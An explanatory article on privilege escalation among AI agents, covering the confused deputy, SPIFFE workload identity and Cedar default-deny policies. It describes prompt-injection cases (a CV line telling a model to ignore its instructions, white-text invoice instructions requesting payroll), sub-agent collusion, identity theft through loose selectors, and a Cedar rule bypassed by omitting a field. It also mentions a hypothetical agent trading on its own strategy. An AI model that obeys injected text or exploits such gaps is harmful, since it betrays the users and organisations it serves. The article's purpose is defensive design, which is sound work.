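# Privilege escalation in multi-agent systems: SPIFFE workload identity, default-deny policies and cascading permissions

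## Agents, permissions and the confused deputy

Privilege escalation, in which a user or program gains or uses rights that nobody granted it, is an old problem in computer security that now also arises with AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through other software, for example by reading someone's mailbox or paying their bills. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a US government project, describes the appeal for companies as decision-making at scale "with limited human supervision". Agents also delegate work to one another and can pass on rights with it, so an agent several steps removed from any person may hold a good deal of power. Three defences address this: SPIFFE, a standard that gives running programs cryptographic identities; default-deny policies, which refuse every request that no rule allows;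 and rules that narrow an agent's permissions each time it delegates.

### Agents, tools and the protocols between them

A language model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools and their descriptions, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, and the software executes the request and adds the result to the model's input. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation broadly enough to cover any request by which a model makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. Including requests that only read data is sensible because many attacks on agents steal data.

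Ana, a hypothetical finance employee, may read invoices, read payroll, send internal mail, send external mail and approve payments. She asks an agent to summarise the March invoices and mail the summary to a colleague. This agent, called the orchestrator, splits up the request, giving the reading to one sub-agent, the reader, and the mailing to another, the mailer. Authority passes from Ana to the orchestrator, then to each sub-agent, and finally to the invoice database or the mail server. This sequence is called a delegation chain. The task needs two of Ana's five rights, to read invoices and to send internal mail.

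The reader would probably reach the invoice database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application in which the model runs. It creates clients, and each client connects to exactly one server, which offers tools. Clients use separate message types to list tools and to call them. The MCP page on tools describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own judgement. The page recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. It requires servers to implement proper access controls, while the architecture page makes the host responsible for security policy and for the user's authorization decisions. How far MCP confines Ana's agents therefore depends a great deal on the people who build the host and the servers.

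A second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to other agents. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the protocol to four objects: an Agent Card, which is a public file stating what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate; a task, with an identifier and a state; the messages that agents exchange; and the artifacts that the work produces. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. The agent negotiates with suppliers' agents over A2A and reads the restaurant's own stock list over MCP. A2A suits agents that belong to different organisations, and a sub-agent that runs inside the same application as its orchestrator does not need it.

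In A2A, the remote agent is opaque to the client, which receives the agent's card and the task's identifier and states but has no access to the agent's tools, memory or plan. This makes the protocol practical between parties that don't know each other. But if Ana's mailer belonged to an outside vendor, her orchestrator could not detect which rights the mailer used to finish the job, or whether it had passed the job to another agent.

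### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

Every link of the chain raises two questions that people often confuse: who is making a request (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). The distinction was already standard in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder defined both terms in the glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The paper uses "principal" for the entity that receives authorizations and is accountable for their use, and "propagation" for a principal with access to something giving access to another principal. Delegation between agents is propagation in this sense, but it happens much faster.

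In an ordinary web application, the only principal that matters is the logged-in user. Surapani and colleagues count five layers of principals in an agent system: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agents, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tools. The person who wants something done, the party that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. A SPIFFE identity helps a mail server establish that a request comes from Ana's mailer. However strong that identity is, it can't establish whether the mailer may send this message to this address for Ana.

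### Beyond the grant, or beyond the task

*Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, defines privilege escalation as a user getting more access than the system normally allows, when the application should have prevented it. The guide calls escalation vertical when the user reaches something reserved for more privileged accounts, such as an administrator's functions. Escalation is horizontal when the user reaches something that belongs to a similar account, as when one customer of an online bank sees another's details. Ana's reader would escalate vertically if it altered the payroll system's settings, and horizontally if it opened the mailbox of another finance employee with rights like hers.

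This definition compares an action with what was granted, but some researchers on agents compare it with the task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines escalation as any action by an agent beyond the minimum that the user's request needs, including messages to other agents as well as tool calls. Its definition draws on Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege, reprinted in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's argument was mostly about limiting damage. A program with few rights can do little harm when it fails, and if someone misuses a right, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

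The same event can be escalation under one definition and not under the other. If the orchestrator and both sub-agents run with all five of Ana's rights, the mailer can send the payroll file to an outside address without exceeding the grant, because Ana may read payroll and send external mail. Sending it is still escalation when measured against the task, because summarising invoices requires neither right. If the reader instead held only the right to read invoices, and the mailer only the right to send internal mail, the same attempt would also exceed the grant, and a simple check outside the model could refuse it.

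Narrow grants are useful in practice mainly because they let a machine detect, by comparing a request with a list, overreach that otherwise only someone who knew Ana's purpose could recognise. But they never catch all of it. With the right to send internal mail, the mailer can still send the summary to the wrong colleague, and the reader can still open February's invoices. Someone could write finer grants, for March only and for one recipient, but they would have to do so for each request, and Ji and colleagues concede that the minimum set of actions is often not known in advance. Their definition leaves that set to an "oracle", a hypothetical judge who always knows what the request needed.

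The definition of privilege escalation also affects how to read experimental results. As long as the grant covers the task, a test that counts every unneeded action will find at least as many escalations as one that counts only breaches of the grant. A defence may score perfectly on the second test while still allowing many unneeded actions within the grant. Here, privilege escalation means gaining or using rights beyond the grant unless the text says otherwise.

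### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a program that did damage without exceeding its own rights. The story took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's staff had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Any customer could run it and name a file for its debugging output. The staff also had the compiler write statistics on customers' use of the programming language to a separate file, (SYSX)STAT, so they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in SYSX. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file for writing,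 the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say which component was at fault. In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence. He found no check that would have fixed it. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, because customers had good reasons to put output there. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because someone with proper access might want output in that directory. Refusing (SYSX)BILL by name would have left other sensitive files unprotected. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had one set of rights from the customer who ran it and another from the licence, and it could not specify which to use when it opened a file. He called such a program a confused deputy.

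Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. This would have prevented the accident, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and proves the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the destination of the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not send output there, even if they knew the file's name. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later gave the first formal account of what it means for a program to be free of such attacks.

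The same distinction between names and tickets appears in current agent protocols. When a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server keeps state between calls, such as a shopping basket, it gives the model an identifier for that state. The MCP guidance warns developers that on a server with authentication this identifier is "a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authorization every time it receives the identifier.

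In a multi-agent system, the confused deputy can be another agent. Ji and colleagues describe attacks in which one agent's message leads an agent with more permissions to act for it, much as an Android app without permission to see a phone's location can get it through the settings app. They also describe collusion, a related Android problem in which two apps combine permissions that are harmless separately. One app reads the user's mail credentials, and the other uses its internet access to send them out. Ana's sub-agents could do the same if one is allowed to read payroll and another is allowed to email outsiders. Neither could leak payroll alone, but they could do it together, and reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss this.

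### Why any agent can become a deputy

Hardy's compiler went wrong because of a specific mistake in one installation, whereas the weakness in language models is general. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in a model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker needs no access to the system if the model reads documents from outside. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate.

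His title draws a comparison with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a website form. Developers can remove the cause of that attack, because a database can keep commands and data strictly separate. He says a language model cannot keep them separate, because it receives instructions and documents as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training the model and carefully marking outside content make an attack less likely to succeed, but he thinks it very possible that nothing will ever rule one out, and he calls such a model "inherently confusable".

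The danger for Ana is that a supplier could add a line in white type to an invoice, asking the reader to reply with the payroll file. The supplier has no rights at Ana's company, but the reader does, and its model receives that line in the same stream of text as its instructions. In Surapani and colleagues' terms, content from the bottom layer has borrowed the authority of the human at the top.

Hardy's remedy only partly works for agents. Once his compiler held two tickets, it would reliably use the right one because a programmer had fixed in the code which output went where. In an agent, the model makes that choice each time, and an attacker may have written some of the text it relies on. Capabilities still limit what a misled agent can reach, but they do not stop it from misusing what it properly holds. David C therefore recommends safeguards outside the model. He also passes on a stricter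 rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. The rule is attractive, but it can block legitimate work. The summary that reaches the mailer may still contain the supplier's words, so under a strict reading the mailer would lose its right to send internal mail, and Ana's colleague would get no summary.

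### Four threats

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, rank hijacked goals, misused tools, and abuse of identity and privilege as the top three risks. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, offer a scheme that fits delegation more closely. Both work for VotalAI, which sells controls for agents, so they have an interest in the gaps being large, but the scheme is useful whatever one thinks of the product. They assume that an attacker may control everything an agent's model writes, but they trust the identity system and the enforcement points, the components outside the model through which every tool call must pass. In a sound design, even a fully hijacked agent cannot exceed the authority delegated to it. They name four threats.

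- An attacker misuses authority that an agent legitimately holds. This is Hardy's case. The mailer may send internal mail, and a line in an invoice leads it to send a false payment request to Ana's whole department.
- An attacker steals a token and uses it elsewhere. Many systems rely on bearer tokens, credentials that work for whoever holds them. If the reader presents one to a dishonest tool server, the server's owner can copy it and read invoices from another machine, without having to fool any model. A sender-constrained token, which works only for the program that received it, is the usual answer.
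- An agent acquires rights that it should not have. Following injected text, the reader asks for permission to send external mail and gets it, or calls the payment tool and finds that nothing stops it. Dantuluri and Sundi define this threat by what the task requires, so it overlaps with misused authority wherever agents start out with too much: if the reader already held all five of Ana's rights, a payment that it approved would fit both descriptions.
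- An attacker takes over a sub-agent, or one of its tools, outright. What matters then is the blast radius, meaning everything the compromised agent could reach with the rights it holds. For a reader with access to the March invoices and nothing else, the attacker gets the March invoices. If the orchestrator had passed on Ana's own credential unchanged, the attacker could read payroll, write to anyone inside or outside the company, and approve payments.

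## How SPIFFE identifies a running program

Ana's invoice database needs evidence of which program is calling before it can apply any rule about who may read invoices. The usual evidence is a shared secret, such as a password or an API key, that developers store with the program. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020), a book by engineers from companies that build or use SPIFFE, explains why protecting one secret creates another to protect. If the company encrypts the API key, it must then protect the decryption key. It can put the decryption key in a secrets repository, but the program then needs a credential to open the repository. Someone could type in the last secret by hand, but that is unworkable on a cloud platform that starts and stops machines all day. Developers who write it into source code tend to publish it by accident.

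The solution is to identify a program by facts that something other than the program can observe. For example, the operating system has a record of the account a process runs under, and the cloud provider has a record of the machine. A trusted component can collect these facts and issue the program an identity, even if the program holds no secret. Google and Netflix had each built an internal system for software identity before Joe Beda called for a common one in 2016. Beda was a founding engineer of Kubernetes, which is widely used to run programs across many machines. His call led to SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone. SPIRE is its reference implementation, and both are open-source projects of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation.

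### The name and its proof

SPIFFE's overview uses the word "workload" for whatever receives an identity: one piece of software, set up for one purpose, which may run as many copies on many machines. A SPIFFE ID is the workload's name. Ana's reader could have this one:

```
spiffe://example.org/finance/invoice-reader
```

The part before the path, `example.org`, is the trust domain, the organisation or department that runs one set of signing keys. Its administrators choose the path. Anyone can type a SPIFFE ID, so a program proves its identity with a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), a short-lived document that contains exactly one SPIFFE ID and is signed by the trust domain's authority.

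### From an unknown machine to a signed identity

SPIRE consists of a central server, which holds the signing keys and a registry of workloads, and a helper program on every machine. The helper is called the SPIRE Agent, but it is not an AI agent.

An administrator first registers the reader. The entry below follows the format of examples in the documentation of Istio, software that manages network traffic between programs:

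```
SPIFFE ID : spiffe://example.org/finance/invoice-reader
Parent ID : spiffe://example.org/ns/spire/sa/spire-agent
Selector  : k8s:ns:finance
Selector  : k8s:sa:invoice-reader
```

The parent ID determines which SPIRE Agents may hand out this identity. The selectors are conditions, and a program must meet all of them to receive the identity. Here the program must run under the service account `invoice-reader` in the Kubernetes namespace `finance`, which is a partition of the company's cluster of machines. Only the name connects the entry to invoices.

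SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* follows one identity from start to finish on a machine in Amazon's cloud. Applied to the reader, the steps are these:

1. The SPIRE Agent starts, obtains a document from Amazon that identifies the machine, and sends it to the SPIRE Server over an encrypted connection.
2. The server checks the document with Amazon and may look up further facts, such as the machine's tags. This is node attestation. If the check succeeds, the server issues the SPIRE Agent an SVID of its own.
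3. The SPIRE Agent downloads the registration entries that it is authorised to serve. It generates a private key for each and asks the server to sign a matching certificate, then stores the results.
4. The reader starts and calls the Workload API, a service that the SPIRE Agent offers on the same machine. The reader presents no password and does not even need to know its own name.
5. The SPIRE Agent gets the caller's process ID from the operating system, then queries the system and Kubernetes about that process. This is workload attestation.
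6. It compares the answers with the selectors and gives the reader the matching SVID and private key.

The server has already signed the certificate by step 4, which matters for short-lived agents. Step 3 also affects how much an attacker can steal from a compromised machine. A SPIRE Agent stores keys for the workloads registered to it, so an attacker with full control of the machine can probably take all of those, but not credentials for other workloads, because the server never sent them there. A broad parent ID weakens this protection because every machine that matches it will hold a credential for the reader, even if the reader never runs there.

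SPIRE does not always remove the need for a first secret. Where no cloud provider can vouch for a machine, SPIRE can use a security chip, an existing certificate or a join token, which is a single-use secret that the server generates. The SPIRE Agent must also verify the server, so it needs some of the server's public keys in advance. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists a setting that skips this check. The setting is meant for testing because, without the check, an attacker between the agent and the server could take control of the whole identity system.

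SVIDs are short-lived, and by default SPIRE replaces a certificate halfway through its lifetime. The reader receives each replacement over an open connection to the Workload API. Under the SPIFFE specification for this interface, every update contains the full set of identities, and a program should stop using any that an update leaves out. An attacker who has copied the key will ignore this rule, so the certificate's expiry date is the more dependable limit.

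### Certificates and tokens

SVIDs come in two main formats. An X.509-SVID is a certificate of the kind used to secure websites, with a matching private key. A JWT-SVID is a signed JSON Web Token, a string of text that a program attaches to a request.

With certificates, the reader and the invoice database can use mutual TLS, the form of the web's standard encryption in which both sides identify themselves. Each side sends its certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, which proves that it holds the key without revealing it. Each then checks the other's certificate against a trust bundle, a collection of the authority's public keys that the Workload API supplies. The connection is then encrypted, and each side has verified the other's name. A dishonest tool server can copy the reader's certificate but can't use it elsewhere, because it never receives the private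 key.

A JWT-SVID is a bearer token, so a thief can replay it. The damage is limited because the token expires and names an audience, the service that should accept it. Payroll should reject a token intended for the invoice database, but a thief can present that token to the invoice database repeatedly until it expires. The sample token in *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) lasts an hour, which is a long time for an automated attack. A service could in principle record each token's unique number and refuse it the second time. But according to the developer documentation for Keycloak, an open-source identity server, this number is optional in JWT-SVIDs and SPIFFE products reuse their tokens, so such a check would also reject legitimate programs.

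SPIFFE therefore recommends certificates wherever possible. They don't work end to end when a proxy or load balancer between two programs decrypts their traffic, so a token may be the only option. A newer format, the WIT-SVID, is a token tied to a key that the program must prove it holds. The specification makes this format optional, and SPIRE disables it by default.

### Identities from another organisation

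If an outside vendor runs Ana's mailer, the vendor's own authority signs the mailer's SVID, and nothing in her company's trust bundle can verify the signature. SPIFFE handles this through federation, in which two trust domains exchange bundles. The Workload API then delivers the vendor's bundle alongside the company's own. A program checking an SVID must use the bundle for the trust domain named in it, and must reject the SVID if the program has no such bundle. If programs pooled all the keys instead, the vendor's authority could sign a certificate in the name of Ana's invoice reader, and her database would accept it.

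In its August 2026 roadmap for the standard, SPIFFE (2026) acknowledges that much of this still depends on manual work. Organisations pick their own trust domain names, with no registry and no technical guarantee that the names are unique. An administrator has to find out through some other channel where a partner publishes its bundle, and then set three parameters correctly. This is tolerable for a vendor with a long contract, but would hardly suit the restaurant manager's agent when it approaches a new supplier. The group plans to explore letting programs find the bundle from the trust domain's name.

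### What an SVID proves

If the invoice database accepts the reader's certificate over mutual TLS, it has proof that the caller holds a private key and that the authority for `example.org` signed a current certificate linking that key to the name `finance/invoice-reader`. If SPIRE worked properly and nobody has stolen the key, SPIRE gave the key to a process that met the reader's selectors when it asked. SPIFFE relies on other software to isolate workloads on the same machine well enough that one can't steal another's credentials.

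SPIFFE gives the database no information about permissions. It "strictly solves authentication", according to *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026), and Avirneni likewise leaves access decisions to a separate policy system.

The certificate also doesn't identify the user. If Ana and a colleague both use the reader, the database receives the same SPIFFE ID for both. The problem gets worse along a delegation chain, because each connection identifies only the two programs it links. In the roadmap's example, the fifth service in a chain can verify that the fourth called it, but not which user's request started the chain or whether a program along the way changed the amount of a transfer. The SPIFFE project wants to add transaction tokens, which are short-lived signed records of the original request, to carry that information.

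A SPIFFE ID also doesn't identify the task a program is working on. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes signing individual tool calls, points out that SPIFFE ties identity to a workload rather than to each message. A program's request for February's invoices therefore carries the same SPIFFE ID as its request for March's.

An SVID can't show whether an attacker has hijacked the model. Attestation checks properties such as the user account, the namespace and the container image (the packaged software from which the program started). Instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice as white text change none of these, so the agent reading the invoice would keep receiving new certificates on schedule while it followed the supplier's instructions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, makes the general point that identity confirms what an ordinary workload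 is, but that an agent's behaviour matters too. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, also judges that mutual TLS alone is not enough to authenticate agents.

X.509-SVIDs address stolen tokens more directly than the other threats Dantuluri and Sundi list. They help contain a compromised sub-agent only if the company uses the separate names to give the reader and the mailer separate rights. They do nothing against Hardy's confused deputy, because the deputy's identity is genuine.

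### When several agents share one name

This assumes that the reader has its own identity, which depends on how the company runs it. If the orchestrator, the reader and the mailer are parts of one process, the operating system reports one process ID, and SPIRE finds the same facts whichever part is calling. Registering three names does not help, because the Workload API returns every identity the caller is entitled to. The process would receive all three, and any code in it could use any of them. A hijacked mailer could then read invoices as the reader, and the database's log would attribute the access to the reader. Keeping the identities separate requires separate processes with different selectors, such as a different Kubernetes service account for each role.

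The same question arises for copies of a single agent. *Agent Identity and Access Management*, a blog post from the software vendor Solo.io, explains that Istio derives a program's SPIFFE ID from its service account, so all copies under one account share an ID. This is fine for ordinary web services, but the post gives a hypothetical example of four copies of a trading agent, one of which starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. after developing its own strategy from experience. The agent's permissions allow every trade, but an auditor would want to know which copy made them. The post proposes giving each copy its own ID, with an ending such as `instance/001`.

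That is a good argument for auditing but a weaker one for permissions, because copies of the invoice reader should normally have the same rights and, by the post's own account, writing policies for identities created on the fly may be the hardest part. Separate identities also add to the server's load. According to SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE*, its memory and processor use tends to grow in proportion to the number of registration entries. A company could often keep one ID per role and record the copy's number in its logs. An identity per copy makes more sense when each copy serves a different user, since a policy could then confine each copy to that user's data.

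Loose selectors cause the opposite problem: they give an identity to a program that should not have it. Istio's documentation contains an example. One registration entry issues the `curl` program's identity to anything in the `default` namespace with the label `spire-managed-identity:true`. It does not check the service account, although the ID contains the account's name. This is harmless in a tutorial, but in a company's cluster, a second program with that label in that namespace would also qualify for `curl`'s identity. An AI agent allowed to start programs there could start one with the label and gain `curl`'s identity and any rights other services grant to it, escalating its privileges without breaking any cryptography.

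### Letting another program fetch the identity

A company that wants to keep its agents in one process could have another component collect their identities through SPIRE's Delegated Identity API, which exists for workloads that the SPIRE Agent can't examine directly. An authorised delegate lists a workload's selectors, and the SPIRE Agent returns the matching SVIDs without further checks. According to SPIFFE's reference, the delegate can, by design, impersonate every workload whose SVIDs it obtains. Making Ana's orchestrator the delegate would be a serious mistake, because its model reads text from outside. If injected instructions reached the API, the attacker could act as any workload that the machine's SPIRE Agent serves. The delegate should therefore be a component that contains no model.

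The newer SPIFFE Broker API is stricter than the older interface. According to the SPIFFE specification for its endpoint, it was developed because companies used to run a small proxy next to each program, and many now run one proxy per machine that handles connections for all of them. Under the old interface, that shared proxy would get its own identity instead of the programs' identities. Under the Broker API, an authorised "broker" refers to a workload by its process ID or by a Kubernetes object. The server must confirm that the workload exists and should collect the facts about it independently. Brokers need SVIDs of their own, must connect over mutual TLS, and must appear on a list of permitted callers.

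Because Kubernetes objects can have custom types, an operator could perhaps define a custom object for each AI agent and obtain separate IDs for agents that share a process. The specification lets each implementation choose the ID. The private keys would have to stay in the broker, because giving them to the shared process would recreate the original problem. An attacker who took over the broker would have every identity it can fetch.

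The Broker API is still "Incubating", which under SPIFFE's stability rules means the maintainers consider the design sound and try to avoid incompatible changes, but may still make them after experience with real implementations. SPIRE lists its version of the API among its experimental settings.

### Is SPIFFE too slow for short-lived agents?

An orchestrator may create a sub-agent for one small job and discard it seconds later. In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) argues that SPIFFE is too slow for this because the latency of issuing X.509 certificates is "incompatible with ephemeral agent creation", but he gives no figure with the claim. This objection is one of his reasons for proposing his own protocol, the Agent Identity Protocol.

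SPIRE's documentation contradicts him if the company has registered the sub-agent's role in advance. The SPIRE Agent already has the signed certificate when the program starts, so the program waits only for a local call and a check of its process. The hundredth invoice reader of the day gets the same stored SVID as the first. However, the Agent doesn't always have the certificate in advance. Its store has a soft limit of 1,000 certificates by default, and according to NewReleases' *github spiffe/spire v1.15.0*, a copy of SPIRE's release notes from May 2026, administrators can now turn off advance fetching for individual entries.

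Prakash's argument is stronger when each new agent needs a name that didn't exist before. A person or program must then add a registration entry at the server, and the SPIRE Agent checks for new entries every five seconds by default. Most of the wait comes from this schedule rather than from signing. In Prakash's own test, his protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total, to a job done by several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, so the whole job took about 2.7 seconds. Waiting five seconds for one new identity would nearly triple that. An administrator can shorten the interval, but this increases traffic to the server.

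The server's capacity is less of a worry. *CRISP* (2024), a paper about protecting stored data from tampering, includes a load test of SPIRE. The researchers added a SPIRE Agent every 15 minutes until they had 25, each responsible for 9,000 entries, and gave the SVIDs lifetimes of 20 to 120 seconds. Because each SVID was renewed halfway through its lifetime, the full load required several thousand signatures a second from one server. The number it signed kept rising as SPIRE Agents joined. When the researchers ran the server inside a protected area of the processor, it fell behind, and they had to divide the work among several servers. They used an old version of SPIRE and measured throughput, but settling the dispute would require measuring how long a new program waits for its first SVID.

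Some of Prakash's other objections hold up better. SPIRE needs servers and a helper on every machine, and he notes that an SVID used for an MCP tool call has no link to the Agent Card that the same agent publishes over A2A. The SPIFFE project acknowledges a related limitation in its roadmap, which is that the standard only works for someone who controls the machine on which the program runs. That rules out Amazon's Lambda and similar services that run code on the provider's machines, as well as managed platforms for AI agents. For a company that rents its agents from a platform, this is a bigger obstacle than a few seconds' delay. The group plans to release a remote version of the Workload API for these environments over the next year. Prakash grants that SPIFFE offers stronger guarantees than AIP for long-running programs in a Kubernetes cluster.

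### Work at the IETF and NIST

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has an effort called Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE). One proposal applies WIMSE to AI agents. *SoulAuth* (2026) cites version 02 of this proposal, dated 28 February 2026, which is an individual draft, submitted under its authors' own names. The proposal introduces a credential that binds an agent's identity to its owner's, which is one of the things an SVID does not do. Prakash judges that this works between two parties but not along a chain of several agents.

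A second draft, AIMS, followed on 2 March. IAMDevBox reports in *IETF AIMS* that the draft's four authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler and Ping Identity, and that it combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth (the common standard for giving an application limited access to an account) instead of inventing a new protocol. Prakash found that its section on authorization read "TODO Security". The link between SPIFFE and OAuth is also unfinished. An IETF draft would let a program identify itself to an OAuth server with its SVID, without storing a separate secret, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes it as a draft in November. According to *AI Identity*, the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

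NIST, the US standards agency, is working on agent identity through the NCCoE project on software and AI agents. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, Fisher and Galluzzo (2026) discussed the case for giving agentic AI a "strong identity foundation". *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design for controlling agents at runtime, interprets the NCCoE's concept paper as favouring separate management of workload identities and the policies that authorise actions, and SPIFFE fits this approach.

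## Default-deny policies and where they are enforced

The invoice database can use a verified certificate to establish that Ana's reader is calling, but someone must still decide what the reader may do. An administrator can list forbidden actions and allow the rest, or list permitted actions and refuse the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing by default in 1975, under the name "fail-safe defaults", and credited the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. They reasoned that if the administrator forgets to permit an action, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas a failure to forbid one can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

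AWS's developer guide *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a policy allowing refunds of "$500 or less", but its sample rule mistakenly tests for an amount below 500. A customer owed exactly $500 would not get the refund, and somebody would soon report the error.

The case for default deny is stronger with agents because they choose their own tool calls. Sajid (2026), in *Securing AI Agents*, argues that allowing by default forces administrators to anticipate every permission they might want to revoke, which is unrealistic when teams add agents every week. Sajid was writing for Diagrid, which sells a platform for running agents, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. Under default deny, forgotten permissions break legitimate work. Istio's *Security Best Practices* recommends default deny but acknowledges that a missing condition can cause an outage.

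Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. These checks depend on a reliable way to identify the source of each request, which SPIFFE provides for programs. Storing the results of checks is risky because the system must update them when someone's rights change. According to Istio's guidance, existing connections may stay open after the network rules change, until an administrator restarts the proxies. An agent could therefore keep using access that the company had withdrawn.

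### The decision and the enforcement point

NIST divides an access check between a policy decision point, which applies the rules to decide whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision. When the reader agent calls the invoice tool, the enforcement point holds the request and sends the decision point the caller's identity, the action and the arguments. It then forwards or refuses the call according to the decision. Many enforcement points can therefore share one set of rules.

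The agent's model should neither decide what the policy allows nor enforce it, because prompt injection could override an instruction such as "never send payroll". AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that AgentCore therefore treats the model as untrusted and checks its tool calls outside the agent. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a security layer underneath agents, points out that if the model did the checking, one successful injection would compromise both the check and what it protects.

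In AgentKernel, a second model may judge ambiguous calls after fixed rules have examined them, and AWS lets a model draft rules from plain English. But in both systems, text that reaches the working agent can't change the rules.

### A policy for Ana's two sub-agents

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed. A Cedar request consists of a principal (the caller), an action, a resource and a context, which holds any further facts. Suppose that the enforcement point takes the principal from the caller's SVID and copies the arguments of the tool call into the context. A short policy for the reader and the mailer could then look like this:

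```
// The reader may read invoices from March 2026.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"spiffe://example.org/finance/invoice-reader",
  action == Action::"readInvoice",
  resource
)
when { context.input.month == "2026-03" };

// The mailer may send mail inside the company.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"spiffe://example.org/finance/mailer",
  action == Action::"sendMail",
  resource
)
when { context.input.recipient like "*@example.org" };

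// Nobody may mail a file labelled "payroll".
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"sendMail",
  resource
)
when { context.input.attachmentLabel == "payroll" };
```

Cedar evaluates every rule against a request, then combines the results. If any `forbid` rule applies, the answer is Deny. Otherwise, if any `permit` rule applies, the answer is Allow. If no rule applies, the answer is Deny. Three requests show the different outcomes:

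- The reader asks for an invoice from March 2026. The caller, the action and the month all fit the reader's rule, and no `forbid` rule applies, so Cedar returns Allow.
- The reader asks for the payroll file. No rule mentions reading payroll, so Cedar returns Deny, even though nobody foresaw the attempt.
- The mailer tries to send a file labelled "payroll" to a colleague at `example.org`. The mailer's `permit` rule applies, but so does the payroll rule, and Cedar returns Deny.

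The order of the rules does not matter. A `forbid` rule mainly protects against `permit` rules added later. If an administrator gave the mailer permission to write to anyone, the ban on payroll files would still hold.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a more general policy engine with its own language, Rego. SPIFFE's tutorial *OPA Authorization with Envoy and X.509-SVIDs* combines it with Envoy, a network proxy. The tutorial's sample rule allows a request only if the path is valid, the method is GET and the caller has the SPIFFE ID of a particular front-end program. A separate line makes refusal the default, given in Open Policy Agent's *Policy Primer via Examples* as `default allow := false`. Cedar has this default built into the language, but a Rego author has to remember to add the line.

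### When a rule produces an error

If `attachmentLabel` is an optional argument that the model fills in, a hijacked mailer can bypass the payroll rule by leaving it out. Cedar then can't evaluate the rule, so it reports an error and ignores the rule. The mailer's `permit` rule still applies, so Cedar returns Allow and the mailer sends the payroll file.

Cedar's designers deliberately chose to have it skip faulty rules. If any error led to a refusal, an application that worked with 100 rules could stop completely because of a mistake in the 101st. Cedar lists the errors alongside its answer, so the application can still refuse. In version 4.11.0, this was still the only behaviour available.

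Microsoft's *Fail closed on policy evaluation errors* (2026) records the opposite decision for an engine that checks agents' actions. Microsoft reasoned that an attacker could otherwise bypass every control by triggering errors, for instance with malformed fields. This is the better choice for agents, because an attacker may well be writing the arguments. A company that uses Cedar can get most of the benefit by refusing any call for which a `forbid` rule produced an error. Skipping a faulty `permit` rule is safe because it only removes a permission.

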